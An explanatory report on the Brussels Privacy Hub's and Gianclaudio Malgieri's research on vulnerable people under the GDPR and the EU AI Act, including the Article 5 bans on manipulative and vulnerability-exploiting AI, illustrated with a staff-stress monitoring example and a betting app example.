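# Brussels Privacy Hub research on vulnerability, data protection and AI

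## What is the Hub's work on vulnerability, and which laws does it interpret?

The Brussels Privacy Hub is a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) in Belgium. Christopher Kuner and Paul De Hert founded it in 2014. It describes its field as all of data protection and privacy law, including AI, and also draws on computer security, sociology and economics. Since 2022 one of its themes has been vulnerability, meaning that some people stand to lose more than others when organisations collect and use information about them, or are less able to refuse. For example, an asylum applicant cannot easily decline to give fingerprints, and a teenager may not notice how a social media feed keeps them scrolling.

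Two European Union laws matter most to the Hub's work on vulnerability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some AI practices and sets duties for others according to their risk. Both laws mention vulnerability but neither defines it, so scholars, regulators and eventually courts must work out who is vulnerable and what the legal consequences are.

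Much of the scholarly writing on that question comes from Gianclaudio Malgieri, a legal scholar with a doctorate from VUB. He is now a professor at Maastricht University's European Centre on Privacy and Cybersecurity, according to the university's undated announcement, *Gianclaudio Malgieri appointed Professor of AI, Data Governance and Fundamental Rights*, which gives Leiden University as his previous employer. Several other accounts of his posts are out of date. The Hub's own staff page still lists him as its Co-Director and as an associate professor at EDHEC, a French business school. Leiden's staff profile, *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, lists him as Honorary Director of the Hub and as an associate professor at eLaw, Leiden's centre for law and digital technologies. "Honorary Director" is his most recent title at the Hub, though it comes from biographies that predate his move to Maastricht.

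The Hub's own contribution was to organise a conference and set up an observatory. The theory is in works that Malgieri wrote or co-wrote, chiefly a 2020 article with Jędrzej Niklas and the 2023 book *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law*. The larger funded projects belong to Leiden. This work overlaps with the Hub's, and the observatory co-published a 2023 report by Carlotta Rigotti and Malgieri on vulnerability in the metaverse, for instance, but the book does not state the Hub's position.

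### VULNERA and the 2022 symposium

The observatory is VULNERA, the International Observatory on Vulnerable People in Data Protection. Malgieri launched it on 15 November 2022 at the Brussels Privacy Symposium, which the Hub runs with the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. The Forum's announcement, *Brussels Privacy Convening Focuses on Empowering Vulnerable and Marginalized People* (2022), describes VULNERA as led by the Hub and supported by the Forum, and mentions a scientific network of more than 30 members. Malgieri and the Forum's Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna became its scientific coordinators. The aims listed in Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri co-organised Brussels Privacy Symposium and launched 'VULNERA'* are debate, education, research and events, and do not include monitoring cases.

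Malgieri's list of people who may be vulnerable "in certain contexts" included women, children, people on low incomes, racialised communities, migrants, LGBTQIA+ people, the elderly and people with disabilities. This wording does not imply that every member of these groups is always vulnerable.

More than 140 people attended the launch, where the argument was about how to detect bias when the law restricts the use of sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR protects people by prohibiting the processing of certain sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. But an organisation that holds no data on ethnicity will struggle to find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. Article 10(5) of the draft AI Act, then still under negotiation, would let developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

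*Brussels Privacy Symposium 2022* (Barros Vale, Demetzou and colleagues, 2023) records the speakers' differing views. Kim Smouter, director general of the European Network Against Racism, argued that the GDPR does not forbid collecting data on equality and that nobody should use it as an excuse for not measuring racism. Smouter wanted no limits on collecting such data, but strong safeguards on its use. Joanna Szumanska of the European Commission agreed that the GDPR permits collection, for example with the consent of the people concerned. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights organisations, was warier and thought that Article 10(5) was in tension with data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should use no more personal data than they need.

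Dale Sunderland, a deputy commissioner at the Irish Data Protection Commission who spoke on the same panel as Chander, cited an August 2022 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice read the category of sensitive data broadly. Sunderland said the ruling extends the stronger protection to more information but may also prohibit some fairly harmless processing. Sunderland wanted lawmakers to think harder about how to allow beneficial uses without asking each person for explicit consent.

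The best example from the discussion supports both sides. Quirine Eijkman of the Netherlands' human rights institute described a Dutch government system that scored people for the risk of childcare benefit fraud and gave higher scores to people with dual nationality. The harm came from using data about a group, which is an argument for restriction. But an outside auditor would also need the nationality data to prove the pattern.

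Smouter and Chander also disagreed less than it might seem. Smouter asked for strong safeguards, and Chander conceded that Article 10(5) was in theory a good approach. Chander's deeper objection was to it becoming the only approach. Chander argued that systems that inherently discriminate against vulnerable groups should be illegal, and that people need better ways to challenge AI decisions about them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to fix a biased system or ban it, which more data will not settle. The symposium also produced no measurement of how often limits on sensitive data have hidden discrimination.

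Lawmakers have since moved closer to Smouter's position. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment to the AI Act extends the legal basis for certain processing intended to detect bias.

### RESOCIAL and VaROS

The next step was to study vulnerable users themselves, and that work moved to Leiden with RESOCIAL, a project on social media and the metaverse. The Dutch Research Council awarded it 863,000 euros. Leiden University's *NWA Project on Vulnerability and Social Media awarded to Gianclaudio Malgieri* notes that the council had planned to fund five projects under the call and chose four. RESOCIAL started in June 2024 and was planned to last two years. Its team combined Leiden lawyers with researchers from Delft, Twente and InHolland, and its partners included the Dutch data protection and consumer authorities, UNICEF, the European consumer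 organisation BEUC and VULNERA.

Leiden University's *RESOCIAL* lists what the team promised to produce: a tested framework for measuring risks and vulnerabilities on platforms, an analysis of gaps in the law with guidelines for the Dutch government, and best practices that could become a code of conduct. Computer scientists at Twente were to work on platform designs that account for vulnerability.

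The project uses a broad working definition of vulnerability. In Leiden University's *How to re-socialise Big Tech?*, Malgieri called users vulnerable if they run a higher risk of having their fundamental rights violated. Szumanska's tentative definition at the 2022 symposium had tied vulnerability to membership of a certain group, which Malgieri's does not require. RESOCIAL studied children and women who are victims of gender-based violence, but also ordinary consumers who more or less have to accept a platform's terms.

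Dependence was the mechanism that most interested the team. Constanta Rosca, a postdoctoral researcher on the project, described a possible vicious circle in which users who depend on a platform hand over more data, and the platform uses the data to learn how to extract more attention and money. Maria-Lucia Rebrean, a doctoral researcher, added that someone with family on another continent may depend heavily on social media and also gain a lot from it, so dependence alone does not prove harm. These were ideas at the start of the project, not results.

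Team members have since published on vulnerability. *Mapping Social Media Dependency*, a 2026 conference paper by Schokkenbroek and colleagues, distinguishes functional from psychological reliance on a platform and treats both as mechanisms of digital vulnerability. Rebrean and Malgieri's *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act.

A successor programme, VaROS (Vulnerability and Resilience in an Online Society), was due to start in August 2026 with 1.4 million euros for two years. Leiden University's *Digital vulnerability exposed* describes what is mainly a synthesis, in which four existing research groups will pool what they know about social media, digital care and housing for older adults, young people's online and offline surroundings, and digital help for neurodiverse young people. They plan to produce a common framework, a policy roadmap and tools for policymakers.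 Malgieri, whom Leiden named as project lead before the news of his move, said in the same piece that resilience should not mean telling citizens to adapt to technology, and he puts the responsibility on governments, platforms and public institutions.

### The GDPR

Such institutions' existing duties to people depend first on the GDPR. When a bank uses software to score loan applicants, for example, each applicant is a *data subject*, an identifiable living person whom the data concern. The bank is the *controller* because it decides why and how to process the data. It needs a *legal basis* for any processing, and Article 6 lists six, including the person's consent, the need to perform a contract, a legal obligation, and the controller's legitimate interests where the person's own interests do not override them.

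Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An applicant who badly needs the money, or who cannot follow the explanation of how the score works, may tick the box without giving consent that really meets that standard. Much of the legal interest in vulnerability starts from cases like this.

Other duties increase with risk. Every controller must build data protection into its systems, but how much it must do depends partly on the likelihood and severity of possible harm. If processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires the controller to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which analyses the risks and safeguards, before the processing begins. Sunderland told the symposium that the Irish regulator assesses risk in context and pays particular attention to people in a vulnerable position.

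The GDPR offers little help in identifying vulnerable people. The phrase "vulnerable natural persons" occurs only in recital 75, which lists the processing of such people's data, particularly children's, among the things that can create risk. Recitals, the explanatory preamble to an EU law, guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 75 doesn't define the phrase, so the bank cannot tell from it whether an applicant deep in debt is vulnerable.

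### The AI Act and its timetable

The same bank also falls under the AI Act. The company that developed the scoring software and put it on the market is the *provider*, and the bank, which uses it, is the *deployer*. Importers and distributors also have duties, as the law firm Cooley notes. The amended text compiled by the firm Osborne Clarke (2026) covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established.

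European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, harmful manipulation, and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, which Article 5 ties to certain listed causes.
- **High risk.** These systems are legal, but under specific duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some belong here because of their use, for example in recruitment, exam scoring or the bank's credit scoring. Others are safety components of products such as surgical robots.
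- **Limited risk.** Article 50 imposes transparency duties. People should know, for instance, that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds little for everything else.

The levels are a simplification. A high-risk system that converses with people must also meet the transparency duties, and general-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have separate rules.

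The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. *Article 113, EU AI Act* sets out the original timetable, which is now partly out of date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives those that fall in December 2026. The timetable is now as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
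| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans, including the one on exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models and governance, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; duties to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
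| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products under EU safety law |

The high-risk duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems, including the bank's, in August 2026, but were delayed by sixteen months. For systems inside products, the delay is a year. Someone harmed by an AI system can therefore invoke the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but not yet most of the duties meant to make high-risk systems safer.

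These changes come from the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The package split into two parts that progressed very differently. The AI part passed quickly. Parliament approved it in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

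The GDPR part is still only a proposal. Its most disputed element was a new definition of personal data, under which the same information could be personal data for one organisation and not for another. In interviews summarised in Leiden University's *The "Digital Omnibus" is a risk for our digital rights* (2025), Malgieri objected that whether data identify someone would depend on what each controller claims to know. This matters particularly for vulnerable people. If the bank's data are not personal data for the bank, the applicant is no longer a data subject in relation to the bank, and the bank no longer has duties to the applicant under the GDPR, however vulnerable the applicant is.

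EU governments rejected that change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the Council, where those governments sit, would keep the existing definition. The Council's position would allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models, with safeguards, so the argument of the 2022 symposium is likely to return. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. In December, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split within the largest political group had paused Parliament's talks.

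## Who is a vulnerable data subject, and what does the GDPR then require?

In *Vulnerable data subjects*, Malgieri and Niklas (2020) began to work out what vulnerability means under the GDPR by separating two disagreements.

One question is who is vulnerable. The universal view is that everyone is, because an organisation that knows a lot about a person has power over that person. The particular view is that only some people are, such as children, asylum seekers or people with disabilities. Singling out groups can stigmatise them, but treating everyone alike can hide how much more surveillance and discrimination some people face.

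Gender is an awkward basis for labelling people vulnerable. Malgieri and González Fuster (2022) note in *The vulnerable data subject* that several data protection authorities, including Spain's and Poland's, have treated being female as a possible source of vulnerability. Gender-based violence affects women disproportionately, and privacy can help protect them from it. But a rule that counts every woman as vulnerable comes close to the old view of women as modest and in need of male help, a view that also shaped early American privacy law.

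The other disagreement is about where the vulnerability lies. It can lie in the processing itself, when someone cannot understand what happens to their data, consent freely or use their rights. The 2020 article calls this decisional vulnerability, and Malgieri's 2023 book calls it processing-based. It can also lie in the effects of the processing, such as discrimination, manipulation or physical harm, which the book calls effect-based vulnerability. A child usually has both kinds. A gay man in a country that criminalises homosexuality may have only the effect-based kind if he fully understands a dating app's privacy notice, but he is in serious danger if the app leaks his data.

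### Layers instead of labels

To decide who is vulnerable, Malgieri and Niklas use the bioethicist Florencia Luna's theory that everyone is vulnerable, but circumstances give some people more layers of vulnerability than others. Layers depend on status, time and place, so people can gain and lose them. For example, a migrant worker whose residence permit is about to expire has a layer that disappears once the new permit arrives. More layers, or more serious ones, justify stronger legal protection.

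Luna assesses a layer of vulnerability by how harmful its effects would be and how likely they are. Luna also considers whether the layer sets off others, and calls this a cascade. The resulting duties are to avoid making layers worse, and to remove them where possible or otherwise reduce them.

Malgieri and Niklas noticed that these tests match the "likelihood and severity" by which Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR measure risk. This is useful because a controller can look for layers of vulnerability in a risk assessment it has to do anyway. It is weaker evidence of what the legislators meant, since almost every field measures risk this way.

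### The evidence in the law and the guidance

Recitals 75 and 38 provide better evidence. Recital 75 mentions children only as a particular example of vulnerable people, so adults can be vulnerable too. Under Recital 38, children need specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights. This is processing-based vulnerability, and the same reasoning applies to some adults. Recital 75 is about physical, material and non-material damage, which is closer to effect-based vulnerability.

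The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board has since replaced, treated power imbalance as central to vulnerability. Its guidelines on data protection impact assessments, which Malgieri and Niklas analyse, list children, employees, mentally ill people, asylum seekers, the elderly and patients, as well as any case of imbalance between the person and the controller. The guidelines also make the vulnerability of data subjects one of nine signs that processing is high-risk.

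National authorities publish lists of processing that requires a DPIA, and they differ in how much weight they give vulnerability. Malgieri's book sorts these lists into groups. In some member states vulnerability counts only together with another risk factor, and in others it is significant on its own.

Scott Skinner-Thompson, an American legal scholar who reviewed the book for Jotwell, calls its reading of the GDPR "aggressive (albeit textually strong)". That seems fair. Neither recital 75 nor the guidelines are binding, but the GDPR's articles require controllers to assess risks to people, which they can hardly do without asking who is most at risk.

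### When a power imbalance is significant

Power imbalance alone would not narrow the category much, since almost any company knows more about what it does with data than its customers do. Malgieri's 2023 book deals with this by contrasting the vulnerable data subject with an average one, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, an idea it borrows from EU consumer law (Faisal, 2024, *Book review*). Malgieri and González Fuster describe the two as the ends of a spectrum, with many people in between.

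A data subject counts as vulnerable in law only if the power imbalance is significant. To judge its significance, Malgieri looks at whether the processing interferes with fundamental rights and how severe the effects are. Children and mentally ill people may meet the threshold by default, while patients and employees meet it only in some contexts. This approach is narrower than the Working Party's list.

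Controllers have to look for vulnerability themselves, and the book gives them three questions to ask:

- Do they specifically target vulnerable people?
- How do their techniques use knowledge about people's weaknesses?
- How much power do they have, for example through control over the processing, powerful data mining or the ability to make data widely available?

An online casino that offers bonuses to people who have just lost heavily would do badly on all three. A debt advice charity also targets vulnerable people, but it uses what it knows to help them and has much less power, so an organisation can't be judged only by whether it targets vulnerable people.

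The weak point is that controllers assess themselves and have an obvious reason to underestimate their power. Malgieri and Niklas had already acknowledged a similar problem in the GDPR's risk duties. They suggested that codes of conduct, certification and guidance from the authorities could limit controllers' discretion.

### What controllers have to do

The distinction between processing-based and effect-based vulnerability matters most for consent. Recital 43 rules out consent as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. The Working Party extended this to employers. Malgieri and Niklas conclude that consent should not count when someone cannot choose freely, although clearer information can sometimes help if the person has difficulty understanding.

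If people are vulnerable only to the effects of the processing, they can still consent, and consent can even be the better option. The Working Party wanted controllers, in principle, to ask for consent before reusing vulnerable people's data for a new purpose. This advice would contradict the warnings against relying on consent if this kind of vulnerability were not treated separately.

A controller that cannot use consent may rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. The Working Party told controllers to consider the balance of power and the actual effect on particular individuals when they do this. If the interests of the people concerned prevail and no other legal basis applies, the processing cannot start.

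The safeguards that Articles 24 and 25 require also depend on the kind of vulnerability. Malgieri and Niklas suggest special forms of consent or information for people who have trouble deciding, and regular audits for people who are likely to face discrimination.

The controller brings these choices together in the DPIA, describing the processing, assessing its necessity, proportionality and risks, and setting out measures to address those risks. The controller must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", and the Working Party expected controllers to justify not doing so. The European Commission originally proposed making consultation mandatory, but Parliament considered that a disproportionate burden.

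If a high risk remains that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection authority. The authority can recommend safeguards or ban the processing.

### A worked example: monitoring staff for stress

Suppose a company wants to use software that estimates how stressed each of its 400 office staff is. The software uses working hours, message times and breaks, and sends managers a weekly score for each person. It does not infer stress from faces or voices, which could fall under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. One employee has an anxiety disorder and has told nobody at work.

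Winau (2024) explains in *Book review* that, under the reviewed book's approach, controllers should recognise when they are probably processing vulnerable people's data, rather than analyse the weaknesses of specific individuals. If a company processes data about 400 people, for example, some of them will almost certainly have an anxiety disorder. Its data protection impact assessment can assume this without the company finding out who they are.

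After describing the software, the company has to ask whether it needs individual scores at all. If the aim is to reduce overwork, an anonymous survey might be enough. If the company goes ahead with individual scores, it cannot sensibly rely on consent, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. It would have to show that its legitimate interests outweigh theirs. A stress score may also count as health data, in which case the company also needs an Article 9 exception.

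The next step is to identify the layers. The estimates of likelihood and severity below are rough judgements for this invented case.

| Layer | Likely harm | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the employer (all staff) | Very likely, moderate: people do not dare to object | Consult staff representatives; let people opt out without their managers knowing |
| Little knowledge of how the score works (all staff) | Likely, moderate: people cannot spot or contest a wrong score | Explain the score in plain language; give each person access to it and someone who can correct it |
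| Anxiety disorder | Fairly likely, severe: the software misreads unusual working habits, and a manager passes him over for promotion | Forbid the use of scores in appraisals and promotions; audit the software for discrimination |
| A condition he has kept private | Less likely, severe: a manager guesses it from his scores | Show managers only team averages; delete individual data quickly |

Dependence and lack of knowledge are processing-based, while the harms in the last two rows are effect-based. The anxiety disorder can also start a cascade. Knowing about the monitoring may make him more anxious, which changes how he works and raises his score, giving him more to worry about. Limiting who sees the score will not fully prevent this, but dropping individual scores would.

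If the company insists on individual scores and cannot bring the risk down, it has to go to the data protection authority.

### Gaps in the method

Winau objects that the book does not explain how different layers produce a high risk, or how much the controller must then do to make the risk acceptable. The table has this problem too. Luna's tests help to rank the four layers, but the company cannot use them to determine whether two moderate harms and two severe ones add up to a high risk. This hardly affects the decision to carry out a DPIA, since the guidelines already suggest doing one. It matters at the end of the DPIA, when the company must decide whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consulting the authority. Later work on measuring severity under the AI Act takes up this problem.

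Winau also finds it unclear whether safeguards must cover everyone, including people who are not vulnerable. In this example they should, because exempting only the anxious employee would reveal his condition. The choice is harder when people need different things. A colleague recovering from burnout might want the same individual warning that makes the anxious employee worse. An optional score that only the employee can see might suit them both, but that solution comes from considering what each person needs, not from any rule about layers.

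Faisal similarly complains that vulnerable people mostly use services developed for average users, and that the book does not specify which mechanisms a controller should activate once a power imbalance becomes intolerable. The book also leaves open whether children, who already have their own rules on consent and transparency, form a third category alongside average and vulnerable data subjects. The existing rules protect children either way, so the answer would mainly affect whether services need separate settings for children and for vulnerable adults.

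Faisal would also have liked more on ethics and on the GDPR's other duties for risky processing, which the book covers only briefly. For the company in the example, those duties include telling the authority, and possibly the staff, if someone leaks the stress scores.

### If everyone is vulnerable

A broader objection is that a label that fits everyone gives no guidance. Transformative Private Law's *Vulnerability*, a blog post about consumer law, argues that the word has become a catch-all term, usually with no way to distinguish degrees of vulnerability or explain which groups deserve special protection. The Working Party's list supports this criticism, because the children, employees, patients and elderly people on it together make up most of the population.

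According to Faisal, Malgieri treats everyone as vulnerable in a general sense but concedes in his book that a legal category covering everyone would be meaningless, so he sets a threshold of significant imbalance. This answers the objection in principle, but the company in the example would still have to decide whether the imbalance of power between it and its staff is significant.

*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022), which concerns consumer law, by contrast treats digital vulnerability as universal because of how online services work. A service can continuously collect data about its users, test different designs on them and personalise what they see. It can therefore learn what each person is susceptible to, or make them susceptible, even if they are an adult outside the traditional vulnerable groups. One of the paper's examples is Pokémon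 Go, a mobile game whose publisher can use data on players' movements and behaviour to adjust events and discounts so that they spend more.

Helberger and colleagues distinguish the potential to be vulnerable, which everyone has, from vulnerability that actually occurs, and they expect a technically skilled user to run less risk than a naive one. This is close to Luna's view. They differ from Malgieri mainly in what they use the concept for. Malgieri wants to know whose data need extra protection, so he has to draw a line between people. Helberger and colleagues want to know whether a commercial practice is unfair, which they can judge by looking at what the company has built. The catch-all objection is therefore a bigger problem for Malgieri's theory than for theirs.

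Infantino and Crea (2025) answer the objection in *Digital Vulnerability for All* by proposing that the law presume everyone is vulnerable online, and members of protected groups more so. Anyone could try to prove otherwise in a particular case. They argue that this would not create impossible duties, because duties would depend on each party's power, knowledge and ability to prevent harm. Their proposal would be easier to apply than Malgieri's threshold, but presuming that certain groups are more vulnerable brings back group labels. Malgieri avoids such labels for fear of adding to stigma, as Darren Grayson Chng notes in SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2023).

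Chng mentions two of the other limits of the theory that the book's eighth chapter covers: a controller may not know that it is processing vulnerable people's data, and focusing too much on individuals can obscure the structural and collective causes of vulnerability. Looking at situations instead of individuals helps with both, as in the stress example, where the company can act on its employees' dependence without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

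According to Winau, Malgieri also argues in the book that legislators should add a general definition of vulnerability to the law, and that there should be regularly updated guidelines on the factors that make people vulnerable and the safeguards that suit them. These guidelines could explain how layers of vulnerability add up. Winau regrets, however, that the book does not propose a concrete definition.

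## Which manipulative uses of AI does the AI Act ban, and which does it miss?

The AI Act does not define vulnerability either, but its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, in Article 5(1)(b), covers only those that people have "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". That list does not clearly include compulsive gamblers, who are easy to exploit.

### How a system finds a weakness

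Software can exploit a person's weakness without diagnosing it. Suppose a betting app records when each customer bets, how much, and what they do after a loss. A model trained on these records predicts which offer will get each customer to bet again, and when to send it. For people who chase their losses, the best time may be late at night after a bad run. The app sends a free bet then, records the response and adjusts the next offer. The company may have asked for software that finds compulsive players, or only for software that maximises revenue.

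Galli and Novelli (2024) point out in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* that Article 5 does not make clear whether its ban covers only systems that use information about a person's weakness. They compare an advertising system that detects money problems and then pushes payday loans with a health system that recommends expensive treatments without considering what people can afford. Both can drive someone into debt, but only the advertising system uses such information. The revenue-maximising betting app falls in between, because it responds to compulsive play even though nobody has labelled that play as compulsive.

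*Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* (Bello y Villarino, 2025) draws on the Australian Ad Observatory, a research project to which volunteers donate data on the Facebook adverts they see. The researchers found adverts for BitStarz, an offshore casino that is illegal in Australia. They also argue that algorithms learn to deliver gambling adverts when people are most susceptible, for example during major sporting events. The donated adverts are good evidence that illegal advertising reached Australians, but weaker evidence about targeting, because they don't show why the platform chose those adverts for those people. They also don't show whether anyone placed a bet as a result.

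### Two bans with different tests

Four conditions must all hold for Article 5(1)(b) to apply:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from one of the listed causes.
- The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
- That behaviour causes significant harm to the person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

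Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, but only against subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise would not have made. Article 5(1)(b) does not require this impairment, since the people it protects are already less able to make informed decisions.

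In practice, an authority has to prove something about the victim under point (b) and about the technique under point (a). The maximum fine for breaching either point is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Malgieri's objection

In *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a May 2024 post on Oxford University Press's blog, Malgieri criticised the ban's list of causes of vulnerability. The ban refers to "any" vulnerability, but the list leaves out employees, patients without disabilities, gamblers, people with addictions, including to social media, and victims of gender-based violence. He concedes that a very broad reading of "specific social situation" might cover some of them. But he says "disability" cannot be read as broadly, because the Act takes its definition from Directive (EU) 2019/882, which requires a long-term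 impairment that, together with other barriers, limits someone's participation in society.

Malgieri also considers "social or economic situation" too vague for a ban. Recital 29's only examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. He thinks the text supports a longer list that includes people on lower incomes, migrants, LGBTIA+ people, and political, linguistic and racial minorities. A company could hardly work out this longer list from the wording.

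Addressing one of these complaints can make the other worse. Article 7, on updating the list of high-risk systems, refers to power imbalance, authority and knowledge, and Malgieri would like the ban to reflect them too. But he accepts that there is probably a reason it does not. Article 7 sets criteria for a regulator, while Article 5 prohibits conduct outright, so companies need to be able to foresee what Article 5 covers. Adding "power imbalance" to Article 5 would close most of the gaps but make the ban even less predictable. Naming the missing groups would be more precise, but legislators would then have to keep extending the list.

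### How the Commission reads the ban

The main official interpretation of the bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025). The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the bans because breaches interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

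The European Commission interprets vulnerability in Article 5(1)(b) to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of weakness, but only when people are more susceptible because they belong to one of the groups the article lists. The ban does not cover exploiting anyone else's weakness.

Age covers children under 18 and older people, who may have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with complex technology. A "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. It is usually long-lasting, but temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also count. Loneliness does not count because anyone can experience it.

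*Exploitation* means using the weakness in a harmful way. This partly answers Galli and Novelli's question. In the European Commission's view, a system that disadvantages poor people by accident, because of biased training data, does not automatically exploit them. That changes if the system targets a close proxy for poverty, such as living in a low-income postcode, or if the company knows that its system discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing about it. Someone's phone model or travel habits are too loose a proxy. The health system in Galli and Novelli's example would therefore probably escape the ban, at least at first.

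*Material distortion* means a substantial influence on behaviour. The company does not have to intend it, and an authority can act before it happens if there is enough evidence that the system is capable of it.

*Significant harm* can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its severity, duration, reversibility and the number of people affected all matter. A harm that would be minor for most adults may be significant for a child. Bello y Villarino asks whether harm can build up over time. The European Commission counts cumulative effects but also expects a material effect on each person. A system that tricks a million pensioners out of two euros each would probably not meet the threshold, even though they lose two million euros in total.

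The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. If it tested the system and took reasonable precautions, this counts in its favour. It is not responsible for changes in a user's behaviour caused by life events it could not have known about.

### Do the guidelines close the gaps?

Migrants, refugees and people with unmanageable debts can now cite an official text that mentions them, which closes some of the gaps and makes "social or economic situation" less vague than it was in May 2024. The text still omits most of the groups on Malgieri's list. For instance, a farm worker whose residence permit depends on the job might qualify through migration status, but not just by having an employer.

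The European Commission says Article 5(1)(a) may apply to purposefully manipulative practices that rely on the weaknesses of groups not listed in point (b). It reads "purposefully" broadly, so the term can cover a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they improve its performance, without any human intending it. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

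Before the guidelines came out, Galli and Novelli worried that this ban would remain a "statement of intent", partly because it was unclear whether it covered dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission has since confirmed that the ban can cover both dark patterns and highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data if they are likely to cause significant harm.

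So a victim of gender-based violence or a person with an addiction still has some protection. But an authority would have to prove that the technique was manipulative and that it appreciably impaired the person's decision. It does not have to prove either when the person is a child.

### Two broader readings

Galli and Novelli would go further and treat the relation between a person and an AI system as a "specific social situation" in itself. They take the idea from sociology and social psychology, where a social situation has participants with goals and roles, rules about how to behave, a setting and a way of speaking. A conversation with a companion chatbot has all of these. For example, the chatbot plays the role of a friend, and the user may come to depend on it. How vulnerable the user becomes would then depend on the system's purpose, where people use it, how autonomous it is, how it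 communicates and what it looks like.

This reading has the advantage of covering people whom the design itself makes vulnerable, a group that also concerns Helberger and colleagues in consumer law. But it has a serious problem as an interpretation of Article 5, because if any interaction with AI can be a specific social situation, the word "specific" adds very little and the list of three causes has almost no limits. The examples in recital 29 are also groups that exist independently of AI. The Commission's exclusion of loneliness likewise suggests a narrower reading, although the Court of Justice could disagree.

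Rejecting this reading would leave a smaller gap in the ban than one might expect, because the European Commission's examples under Article 5(1)(a) include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it. The possible harms include suicidal behaviour.

Bello y Villarino proposes another broad reading, which would cover a mixture of personality traits, earlier addictions and cognitive differences at a given moment. One example is a system that collects the dates on which people's close relatives died and uses the anniversaries to sell them services. The legal argument relies on Directive 2019/882, which also mentions people with "functional limitations", including pregnant women and even travellers with luggage. This is not very convincing, since recital 29 refers to that directive only to define disability. But the anniversary example shows a weakness in the ban. AI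 can target people during a bad hour or a bad week, while Article 5(1)(b) mostly protects them according to characteristics that last much longer.

### The betting app, element by element

The betting app might learn to send free bets to people who are chasing their losses. The condition about placing a system on the market or using it is easy to meet here. If the betting company bought the software from a specialist firm, the ban applies to both companies, each within its own responsibilities.

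The cause of the vulnerability is much harder, and the answer depends on the customer.

| Customer | Does the weakness have a listed cause? |
|---|---|
| A 17-year-old using a parent's account | Yes, age |
| An adult deep in debt who bets in the hope of paying it off | Probably, because over-indebtedness can count |
| An adult deep in debt who would bet compulsively anyway | Doubtful, because the weakness comes from the compulsion and not from the debt |
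| A well-paid adult who bets compulsively | Not on the Commission's reading, unless the compulsion is a disability |

A court might accept that a severe gambling disorder is a long-term mental impairment, because the disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis and can last for years. But Malgieri thinks the definition of disability excludes addictions as such, and an authority would at least have to show that the disorder limited these customers' participation in society.

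To prove distortion, an authority would need evidence that the offers can make people bet substantially more than they otherwise would. The best evidence may come from the company itself, because businesses often test offers by sending them to some customers and not to others. Such a test would show how much the timing matters. Losing twenty euros would not count as harm, but losing one's savings or becoming seriously depressed clearly would.

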